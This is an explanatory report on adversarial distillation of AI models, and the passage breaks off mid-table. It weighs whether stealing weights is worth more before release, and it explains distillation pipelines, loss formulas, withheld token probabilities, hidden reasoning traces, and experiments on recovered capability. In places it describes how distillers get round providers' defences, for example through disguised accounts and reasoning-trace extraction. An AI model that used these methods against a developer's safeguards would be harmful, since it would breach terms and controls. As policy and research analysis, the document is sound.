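# Why Unreleased AI Models Cannot Be Distilled, and How Much That Adds to the Value of Their Weights

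## The claim and the terms it rests on

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from enormous amounts of text and then answers questions in writing. Training one of the best is very expensive, and a company that lags behind the leaders has two ways to copy their work. It can send a leader's model questions, millions if necessary, and train its own model on the answers, or it can steal the file that holds the model. The first method works only on a model that outsiders can reach. If a developer keeps a finished model in-house, a rival can copy it only by stealing the file.

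This asymmetry suggests that the weights are worth most to a thief before release. That seems almost obvious, but how much it matters is less clear, because the difference in value depends on how much a rival learns from a released model's answers. People who follow the subject closely disagree widely about that.

### Weights, answers and who gets to ask

The file contains the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever holds the file can run the model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said the file for one of today's leading models is probably several terabytes, which makes stealing it "non-trivial but possible". Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. A thief gets the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months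 of research or the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and can modify the model afterwards.

According to a 2024 study of how to secure weights by RAND, the American policy research organisation, the thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the developer fixes before training starts. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and it may be possible to infer it from them. Neither requirement is much of an obstacle to modest use. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or word fragments), at a time when GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train.

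Customers have no access to a model's weights. They use the model through an API, an interface that takes their questions and returns its answers. API access is enough for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and companies routinely apply it to their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheap, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Today, distillation mostly means prompting a strong model and training a weaker one on what it writes.

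Adversarial distillation is the distillation of a competitor's model against its terms of use, usually through disguised accounts. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, the student's eventual ability depends partly on the number of outputs the distiller can obtain and partly on the computing power available for training. A distiller can obtain no outputs from a model that nobody outside its developer can query.

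A released model is one that the public or paying customers can query. Only a short list of approved organisations can query a model in restricted release. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in this way in April 2026 because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the general public. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that roughly 50 organisations got access, including Microsoft and Apple. An unreleased model is a finished model that only its own developer uses. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, and RAND notes that nobody then gains anything by guarding a particular copy.

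### A broken contract and a stolen file

The law also treats the two ways of copying differently. A company that distils a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service it accepted, which is a breach of contract. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) examines the more serious legal claims and finds that most of them fail. Copyright claims fail because distillation does not copy the model's code, and because an AI system cannot be the legal author of its answers. Patents are a poor fit. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to hide, but anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers. The distiller's main legal risk comes from how it gains access. Using false accounts to return after the developer has cut off access could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, although an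 ordinary breach of terms generally does not.

Taking weights is plainly theft. The thief breaks into the developer's systems, or works through an insider, and leaves with a file the developer kept secret. American courts already have some experience with similar cases. In January 2026, Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, became the first person found guilty of AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, for taking large volumes of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. Politicians nonetheless tend to call both distillation and taking weights "theft", and the House bill against distillation is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

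Sokhansanj allows that the trade-secret case would look different if distillers obtained things that ordinary users never see, such as full reasoning traces (the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer) and token probabilities (the model's probability for each possible next word or word fragment). By that logic, every answer from an unreleased model would probably count as a secret, since no customer has seen one. A rival who got such answers through an insider would be much closer to committing theft than one who distils a public chatbot.

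### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the claim runs as follows:

1. The outputs of released models carry capability to rivals, who can train on them.
2. Unreleased models give rivals no outputs.
3. So before release the weights have no substitute, and a rival who wants the model must take the file.
4. So stealing the weights is worth most before release.

Nobody seems to have published all four steps in a row. The list joins parts that different people wrote for different purposes.

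The most common part of the claim is that released models can be distilled, and it usually appears without the rest. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, describes Anthropic and OpenAI losing tens of billions of dollars on models that, "once released", open models (mostly Chinese) distil and turn into commodities. *Release tension* (2026), an Economist article on why the two companies were withholding their latest models, gives the plainest statement of the second step, that the surest way to stop plagiarism of a model is to deny would-be distillers access. The article counts this as one commercial benefit of withholding a model, along with saving scarce computing power and pushing customers towards the developer's own tools. It does not discuss how withholding a model affects the value of its weights.

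RAND provides much of the third step. It calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they combine computing power, training data and improvements in method, and a rival without the weights has to assemble all three itself. But RAND assumed models that customers use online, and its case for guarding weights does not depend on whether a model has been released.

The closest thing to the whole argument is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which China wants the models of an invented American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence believes it can steal weights perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leadership has to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one, at the risk that OpenBrain's defences improve in the meantime. It waits, and OpenBrain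 then decides not to release Agent-2, citing its dangers but also wanting it for the company's own research. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. About 25 servers each leak about 4% of a file of some 3 terabytes, and the active part of the operation takes under two hours. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a second scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project, the theft also succeeds, after OpenBrain has begun post-training Agent-2, the refinement stage that follows the bulk of training.

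This supports the fourth step less than it seems to. OpenBrain has already released Agent-1 by the time the Chinese leadership considers stealing it, so even in the story a released model's weights are valuable. The leadership later makes its decision because of how good Agent-2 is, not because outsiders can't query it.

### Where the argument could fail

Stealing a model's weights before release is worth more than stealing them afterward only because release lets rivals copy part of the model through distillation. If distillation transferred nothing, a thief would gain as much from the weights the day after release as the day before. Anyone who thinks distillation is overrated should therefore also doubt that release makes much difference to what the weights are worth, even if they agree that companies should guard them.

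*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) says that outputs from a leading model give a student model's reasoning a fantastic start but are not the main driver of Chinese progress. Toner's testimony similarly says that distillation gives Chinese companies at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason they follow so closely. By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes rivals acquiring powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. Anthropic's position on open-weight models is more measured, holding that distillation cannot bring China level with the United States but can bring it "to within a few months". Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the question, which is a reason to prefer measurements to its claims.

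It is hard to measure how much distillation helps. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank paper that takes the threat very seriously, concedes that a direct test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In smaller experiments, researchers train a student model and check how much of the teacher's advantage it picks up. The behaviour of companies that run distillation campaigns is also evidence. One redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. CNAS argues that firms in such a competitive market would not run these campaigns if they did not benefit from them. That seems a fair reason to think distillation helps, but it gives little indication of how much.

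The second step is nearly true by definition, but companies do publish some of what their unreleased models produce. OpenAI has shown solutions to hundreds of mathematics problems, and an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased version of Claude. Anyone can train on these outputs, but they are very few compared with the more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies. Restricted release is the harder case, because 50 organisations have a great many employees and any of them might pass answers on. That case depends on how long such capabilities have stayed exclusive in practice.

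Taken literally, the third step is false. Given time, a rival can always build its own model of equal ability, and it can get help that involves neither the weights nor the answers. Toner points to algorithmic secrets, the private know-how of training, which may be as short as a sentence and which researchers often take with them when they change jobs. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to the leading American developers. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) splits Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. Keeping a model in-house prevents distillation of that model but leaves most of the other channels open. So the step needs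 narrower wording: before release there is no substitute for the weights as a way of copying *this model*, and the advantage of having the copy lasts until the rival would have matched the model unaided.

The remaining step, the fourth, compares the value of stealing weights before release with the value of stealing them after. Stolen weights remain valuable after release because their holder can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, which distillation from a public API does not make possible. The premium for stealing early is therefore the difference between two positive numbers, and it could be small.

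The step also concerns the value of the weights, not the odds of stealing them. RAND observes that serving customers online limits how far a company can isolate its models. A developer could in principle isolate an unreleased model more fully, but developers keep such models to use them, above all for their own research, and every server that runs a copy holds the weights. The thieves in *AI 2027* take Agent-2 from such servers.

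### Models that stay inside

Until recently the period before release looked like a short delay. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released. More than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills that many of their colleagues no longer believe these models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that the company may hold back even if doing so hurts the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

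The remark was about how Anthropic trains and uses its models, but it applies to theft too. *Model access for third parties*, an essay on who gets to use the best systems, lists five ways outsiders could fall behind and expects non-release to be the most severe, ahead of delayed deployment. A rival that fails to steal the weights of a delayed model can wait a few months and start distilling, but if the developer never releases the model, stealing the weights remains the only way to copy it until somebody else builds one as good.

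## How a rival trains a model on another model's answers

Distillation is mostly data collection, followed by fairly ordinary training. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes a pipeline in which the distiller gathers prompts, sends them to the teacher model, stores the responses, cleans them up on its own computers and trains the student model on what remains. The paper's cost accounting includes only prompts and queries and treats everything afterward as free. Training a large model does cost money, but this accounting separates the work that depends on the teacher's developer from the work that doesn't. That distinction matters for an unreleased model because outsiders cannot query it.

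### From a skill to a training set

The distiller first picks a skill, because the student will learn only what the prompts bring out of the teacher. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the usual targets are mathematical and scientific reasoning, the interpretation of images and diagrams, general problem-solving, and agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and debugs code over many steps with little supervision. The obvious way to learn where the teacher is ahead is to try it, but a distiller can also use the scores its developer publishes.

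The rival next needs prompts to send to the teacher. For the Microsoft paper *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 200,000 prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations and collected an answer to each from the chat version of GPT-5. Prompts that bring out a particular advanced skill are harder to find, and Libon and colleagues note that producing them at scale is costly. They therefore set separate budgets for distinct prompts and total queries. A distiller with more queries than prompts can repeat a question when the teacher gets it wrong, but one with fewer queries than prompts has to choose which questions to ask.

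Every API returns the text of the answer, and some also return token probabilities or a record of the tools the model called. The distiller then throws out the bad answers. It can compare a mathematical result with a known solution or run code to see whether it works. For tasks that are harder to check, it can use another model as a judge. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, did this to keep only the successful attempts when it generated training data for Kimi K2, according to *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), a blogger's survey of the research. The teacher is involved in filtering only if the distiller chooses it as the judge.

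### Matching probabilities or matching words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $q_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over every token $j$ in the vocabulary. $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens get a larger share.

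Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave the technique its name, trained the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for option $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's, both at the same temperature. Training tries to reduce the loss $L_{\text{soft}}$, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The same formula works for image labels and tokens.

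Copying all the probabilities teaches the student more than copying only the top answer, because the probabilities of the wrong answers also carry information. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training set of handwritten digits. Once they had corrected the student's bias against the missing label, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the small probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits.

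Temperature matters because those probabilities can be tiny. A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and the loss would hardly register either. Raising $T$ during training makes the difference visible, and the student goes back to $T = 1$ afterwards. Where the distiller also knows the correct answer $c$, it can add a second term:

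$$L = (1-w)\,T^2 L_{\text{soft}} + w\,(-\log q_c)$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the known answer counts, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small $w$. They computed $q_c$ at a temperature of 1. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the higher temperature, which reduces the soft term's influence on training by about that much.

All of this requires the teacher's probabilities. When an API returns only text, the standard method, as *SODA* (2026) describes it, is to fine-tune the student on what the teacher wrote:

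$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$. $q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. This is the ordinary objective for training a language model, with the teacher's answers in place of text from the web.

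Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into a" and only three words can follow. The probabilities below are invented. The last two columns show how strongly one training example pushes each of the student's scores up or down, at a temperature of 1.

| Next word | Teacher | Teacher at $T = 2$ | Student | Push from the teacher's probabilities | Push from one sampled answer, "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
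| cup | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.40 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| mug | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.10 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| glass | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

Each push is the target minus the student's probability. With the teacher's probabilities as targets, training raises "cup" and "mug" and lowers "glass". With the sampled answer, the target is 1 for "cup" and 0 for everything else, so training also lowers "mug", even though the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. If the distiller collected 100 answers to this prompt, about 80 would be "cup", 15 "mug" and 5 "glass", so the average pushes would be about +0.40, +0.05 and −0.45, the same as with the teacher's probabilities.

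Sources disagree about whether to call this practice distillation. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* argues that training on collected answers is technically almost unrelated to what Hinton and colleagues did, which was to train a student on the teacher's probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* holds that sampling from the teacher arrives at the same objective. The second view is right on average over many samples, but a distiller usually collects only one or a few answers per prompt, which gives a much noisier signal. Hinton and colleagues observed that a student can often learn from far less data when it has the probabilities, so a distiller with only text has to make more queries to compensate.

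### Who still returns token probabilities

A rival can now get little more than text from the leading American models. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, needed token probabilities for a benchmark, so they tested four developers' APIs in July 2026. Anthropic had never offered them. Google's main API returned an error for every Gemini generation after 2.5. xAI, the developer of Grok, accepted the request but left out the probabilities without notice. Only OpenAI still returned them for its newest models, and for GPT-5.1 and later only with reasoning switched off.

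OpenAI has also reduced the number of candidate tokens its models list at each position. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 listed up to 20, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 listed at most five and the original GPT-5 listed none. Libon and colleagues attribute many providers' restrictions to the risk that outsiders would extract information about the models.

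The APIs for some Chinese models reveal more. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) found documentation for DeepSeek's API and a hosted version of Kimi that lists up to 20 candidates, though some of DeepSeek's reasoning models may not offer the option. This is little help to a rival trying to catch up with the leading American companies. DeepSeek and Kimi's developer also publish model weights, so anyone can compute the probabilities directly.

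### Traces, grades and new tasks

Distillers who get only text can still choose which text to ask for, and the most valuable kind is probably the reasoning trace. The loss is still $L_{\text{text}}$, but $y$ is much longer. A bare answer to a hard problem may give the student only a few tokens to learn from, while a trace gives it every intermediate step. Producing good traces from scratch takes a lot of work. By the blogger's account of DeepSeek's R1 model, the company generated 512 candidate responses at each of thousands of training steps on a very large model, then filtered that model's output down to 600,000 reasoning examples. A distiller who can collect traces skips that work. One who can collect records of a model using tools also avoids building simulated tools and users, as Moonshot had to.

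Developers therefore hide the traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls them protected reasoning, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown customers summaries instead. The summaries seem to be less useful for training a student. Students trained on exact traces of coding and defensive-security work outperformed students trained on summaries, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, as reported by O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that paying customers need the traces too, because they are often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

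A distiller can also use the teacher as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. A program can score a mathematical answer but not an essay or medical advice, so trainers have a strong model mark these against a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had sent Claude rubric-based grading tasks. The Frontier Model Forum says some distillers also ask the grader to explain its whole method, including how it spots errors and weighs criteria, and then use the explanation as training text. Grading gives the distiller a judgement on the student's own work, which no collection of the teacher's answers contains, but it requires a query for every attempt.

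The teacher can also write the training tasks, which helps a distiller who is short of good prompts. Libon and colleagues mention campaigns whose prompts aimed to create a broad range of such tasks. A task with a checkable answer stays useful for longer than a grade, because the student can practise on it indefinitely without querying the teacher again.

### Training on the student's own attempts

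Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers is a form of off-policy training, meaning the student learns from text it did not write. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the weakness is that the student practises only in situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, nothing in the training data covers what to do next, and the errors compound over a long answer. The lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner ends up in.

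On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token of it. The usual measure is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at each position is

$$D(q \parallel p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

with $q_i$ and $p_i$ again the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token $i$. It is zero when the two models agree. Implementations differ in how many tokens they compare. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), some use the whole vocabulary and some a subset of likely tokens, while the cheapest use only the token that the student wrote. In the coffee example, a student that writes "glass" incurs a penalty of $\log(0.50/0.05)$, or about 2.3. A student that writes "cup" gets $\log(0.40/0.80)$, about −0.7, which counts as a reward.

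Training then proceeds in rounds. In each round, the student writes a batch of answers, the teacher returns its probability for each token in them, and the trainer adjusts the student. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says that the student determines where the supervision falls and the teacher supplies the probabilities there. A distiller cannot collect those probabilities beforehand, because the student has not yet written the answers they apply to, so the teacher has to stay available throughout training.

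On-policy distillation is worthwhile for anyone who can use it. Alibaba's Qwen3 team reported that it took 1,800 GPU hours, against 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and gave a better score on competition mathematics. But the team had the teacher's weights, and Thinking Machines Lab's replication also used an open-weight teacher. An outsider querying a closed model would struggle to do the same, because the method needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student wrote, and the probabilities OpenAI still returns are only for tokens its own model writes. Chi and colleagues also point out that the two models may split text into tokens differently, which is a further obstacle.

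So researchers have looked for versions of on-policy distillation that work from text alone. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) requires the training signal to draw useful guidance from the teacher's text and to apply to what the current student writes. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several approaches, including asking the teacher for scores in words and building a rubric for each prompt.

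Chi and colleagues' method is the most relevant here because it doesn't need a live teacher. They trained a second model, a discriminator, to score the teacher's stored answer above the student's new answer to the same prompt, and they trained the student to raise its own score. When they updated both models together, training stayed stable and beat plain fine-tuning on the same answers. When they froze the discriminator instead, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps, with answers as long as 1,300 tokens. The teacher supplied only one answer to each of the 200,000 prompts, and the distiller could store them all before training began.

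### What happens without access

The steps differ a good deal in how much they ask of the teacher:

| Step | What the distiller needs from the teacher |
|---|---|
| Choose a skill | Nothing, though trial queries help |
| Write prompts | Nothing, or text if the teacher writes the tasks |
| Collect answers | Text |
| Collect reasoning traces | The full working, not a summary |
| Match probabilities | Probabilities for the candidate tokens at each position |
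| Grade the student's attempts | A text reply to every attempt, during training |
| On-policy distillation with probabilities | Its probability for every token the student writes, during training |
| On-policy distillation with a discriminator | Stored text answers |
| Filter and train | Nothing beyond what the distiller has already collected |

The teacher enters the objectives only as $p_i$ or $y_t$, and a distiller can't get values for either from a model that nobody outside its developer can query. The distiller can still carry out the steps that don't need the teacher, but those steps alone don't distill the model. If it uses another model's outputs in the formulas, it distills that other model instead.

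Withdrawing a model protects it less than never releasing it, because the distiller keeps the answers it has already stored and can go on using them with the discriminator method. Withdrawal does stop the grading and any on-policy training that uses live probabilities. A developer can also restrict what distillers get without closing the API. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that such restrictions reduce the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. If that holds up, a released model can come fairly close to an unreleased one in how little it leaks.

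### What distillation leaves to the rival

Even a distiller with unlimited access to the teacher model has to supply a good deal itself. The largest item is pretraining, the long first stage, before distillation, in which a model learns language, broad reasoning and general knowledge from huge amounts of text. In Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics experiment, the student had been pretrained and then trained on 400,000 teacher-written examples before on-policy distillation began. A rival that hasn't pretrained a model can download an open-weight one, as the developer of the coding tool Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, but then its starting point is no better than what anyone else can download.

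On-policy distillation is particularly poor at filling gaps in the student's knowledge. The teacher scores only what the student writes, so it can't reward a fact the student never produces. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text can introduce new facts, but only those that the distiller's prompts bring out. The student can also pick up the teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

A rival also needs a large enough student model, because a student with too few parameters can't hold everything the teacher's outputs convey, however many of them the rival collects. Hinton and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they shrank their student to 30 units per layer. The student then did best at moderate temperatures, which led them to suggest that a student much too small for its teacher learns better if it ignores part of what the teacher provides.

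The computing power needed to train on a token depends on the size of the student, not on which model wrote the token, so a rival that wants a student as large as the teacher needs a large model's computing power for every pass through the data. With reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, the rival's own chips also have to generate all of the student's attempts. Distillation spares the rival some failed experiments and a lot of the work of producing training data, but the rival still needs enough chips to train the student.

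## How much capability distillation recovers in experiments

To measure how much a student picks up from its teacher, researchers need three scores on the same test: the student's before training, the student's after training, and the teacher's. The recovered share, r, is the part of the gap between student and teacher that the training closed:

$$r = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

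In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the student model initially solved 4.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, while its teacher solved 44.6%. After training on 2,000 of the teacher's written solutions, the student solved 43.0%. It closed 39.0 points of the 40.6-point gap, so r = 39.0/40.6 = 0.96.

An r of 0 means that the student learned nothing the test can detect, and an r of 1 means that it caught up with its teacher. A student that gets worse has a negative r, and one that overtakes its teacher has an r above 1. The ratio is unstable when student and teacher start close together, because a small change in the student's score is divided by a small gap. For this reason, *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, reports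 the raw changes next to every ratio. When its student learned to write summaries, it closed 92% of the gap on length but only 12% on faithfulness to the source text. Since r varied that much within one task, a single value is unlikely to hold for a whole model.

### Probabilities against written solutions

Nie and colleagues made their teacher by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters, on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems. The student was the same model without the fine-tuning. They then varied what the student learned from:

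| What the student trained on | Score on GSM8K | r |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, with no teacher | 7.4% | 0.08 |
| The teacher's probabilities for its likeliest tokens, on the maths questions | 8.8% | 0.12 |
| The teacher's probabilities for all tokens, on the maths questions | 26.9% | 0.56 |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 0.96 |

The student in the first row had no contact with the teacher and still got an r of 0.08, so the student in the second row learned almost nothing from the truncated probabilities.

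Text clearly beat probabilities because of which positions the student saw, even though a full set of probabilities contains more information about each position than a single sampled word. The student received the teacher's probabilities only for the words of the question, never for a solution. It could learn how the teacher would continue a sentence such as "Ann buys three boxes of". But the teacher's fine-tuning had taught it to work through problems step by step, and that skill shows only when the teacher writes out the steps.

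By another measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's probabilities, the student with the full probabilities closed 99% of the gap and the student with the truncated list closed 98%. But Nie and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia text, where a model that has studied math word problems behaves much like one that hasn't, so two models can score almost the same and still differ greatly in how well they solve math problems.

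The choice of prompts mattered almost as much as the kind of access. When the student learned from the full probabilities on Wikipedia text instead of maths questions, r fell from 0.56 to 0.15. Results also depended on the skill being distilled. When the teacher had learned to write short programs, truncated and full probabilities each recovered about 0.45 of its advantage, and written solutions recovered all of it.

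Returning only a few token probabilities therefore doesn't limit a distiller to 12%, because any API that answers questions also returns text. Nie and colleagues point out that a distiller could also ask for the probabilities for the next token, pick a token, append it and ask again, which amounts to having the teacher write a solution. The American developers who have withdrawn token probabilities have probably made distillation less efficient without preventing distillers from copying the skill.

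The 0.96 is closer to an upper limit than a typical result. Student and teacher started from the same weights, and the teacher's whole advantage came from a few thousand training examples, so it isn't surprising that a couple of thousand solutions could transfer it. Nobody distilling Claude starts from Claude's pretrained weights. When Nie and colleagues tried a teacher almost three times the student's size, training on truncated probabilities no longer brought the student any closer to the teacher than training without a teacher did, although they didn't measure r in that test.

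### Commercial models as teachers

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to those a rival would face. They trained a student, Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B, on the outputs of three commercial models. The student saw only the summaries of the models' reasoning that the APIs return. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on questions and correct answers without reasoning. The second test, MATH, consists of much harder problems, many from school competitions.

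| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Outputs of Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Outputs of GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The student's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from almost zero to more than half. On MATH, the best of the three teachers raised its score about five points more than the bare answers did, and the worst raised it less than one point more.

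The same student also learned from an open-weight teacher with 7 billion parameters. The teacher solved 87.2% of the GSM8K problems and the student about 57%, so r is about 0.65. On MATH, the teacher solved 61.8% and the student 15.2%, so r is about 0.23.

Both figures depend on which starting score is used. A starting score below 1% on grade-school math problems probably means that the untrained model seldom sets out a solution in the expected form, and teaching it to do so takes little training. If the baseline is instead the copy trained on answers alone, r barely changes on GSM8K (0.64) but drops to about 0.08 on MATH. This second baseline seems fairer for judging what a rival gains, because a rival can get problems with known answers without querying anyone's model. The experimental setup may also explain some of the weak result on MATH. The researchers cut off the open-weight teacher's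 solutions at 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to solve a hard problem, and a 3-billion-parameter student may be too small.

In 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, found a similar split in open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these students were about as good as ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap on tasks the training data didn't cover well. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Because they were trained on ordinary chatbot answers, before models wrote long worked solutions, the negative results don't carry over to today's distillation. How a student sounds is still a poor measure of what it can do.

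### Students that get worse

A rival also has to choose which teacher model to copy. Several studies had suggested that a small student learns more from a middling teacher than from the strongest one, a pattern researchers call the capacity gap. If this were a general rule, it would also affect the value of weights, because rivals would gain the least capability by training on the best models' answers.

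Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, noticed that earlier studies compared students only after distillation. They added the scores from before distillation, using the data from one of those studies, students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and five mathematics tests. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so r was negative and the earlier comparisons had mostly been between students that distillation had harmed. A remedy the earlier study had proposed for the capacity gap seemed to work largely because it changed the student less.

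Their explanation is that recent models already reason well when training starts, and that imitating the teacher's solutions overwrites some of what they know. Another possibility is that the student adopts the teacher's way of reasoning without using it well, which would be shallower damage and easier to undo.

Training on a teacher's outputs can also lower a student's scores in agentic coding, which is much closer to what rivals want from a leading model. *SWE-OPD* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter student on the coding sessions of a 27-billion-parameter teacher, and the student's scores fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points on all three benchmarks. However, the researchers had kept sessions in which the teacher failed or ran out of room, and they expect that training only on successful sessions would recover part of the loss. On-policy distillation from the same teacher did help, but it needs the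 teacher's probabilities for the student's own text.

A negative r mostly shows that careless distillation can make a model worse. A company that tests its model before and after training will notice the lower score and discard the result. It will have wasted some money but will still have its original model, so the realistic minimum for r is about 0.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks where distillation ought to help. From 23 reasoning tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard collection, they picked the 15 on which teachers beat students by more than 30 points on average. This time most students improved, although four or five of the tasks, depending on which pair of teachers the researchers compared, still showed little gain or a loss. Among the tasks where distillation worked, the capacity gap appeared in eight of eleven when they compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter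 one, but in only two of ten when they compared a teacher that reasons briefly with one that reasons at length. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's.

The earlier studies made strong teachers look worse partly because they kept only the problems both teachers had solved. That is a sensible experimental control, but it removes the hard problems that only the stronger teacher can solve, which are the ones a distiller would pay for. This evidence suggests that a rival should usually copy the strongest model it can access, and that a student learns at least as much from that model's answers as from a weaker one's.

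### Larger students

Most of these students are tiny by commercial standards, so it matters whether r rises or falls as they grow. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, distilled each model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family from the next size up. They trained on grade-school problems and tested on 581 olympiad-level ones. In a separate run they trained on 120 short programming tasks and tested on 164 others. Since most of the teachers also appear in the experiment as students, their untrained scores give r:

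| Student | Teacher | Gain on olympiad maths | r | Gain on code | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | +4.30 points | 0.27 | +3.66 points | 0.15 |
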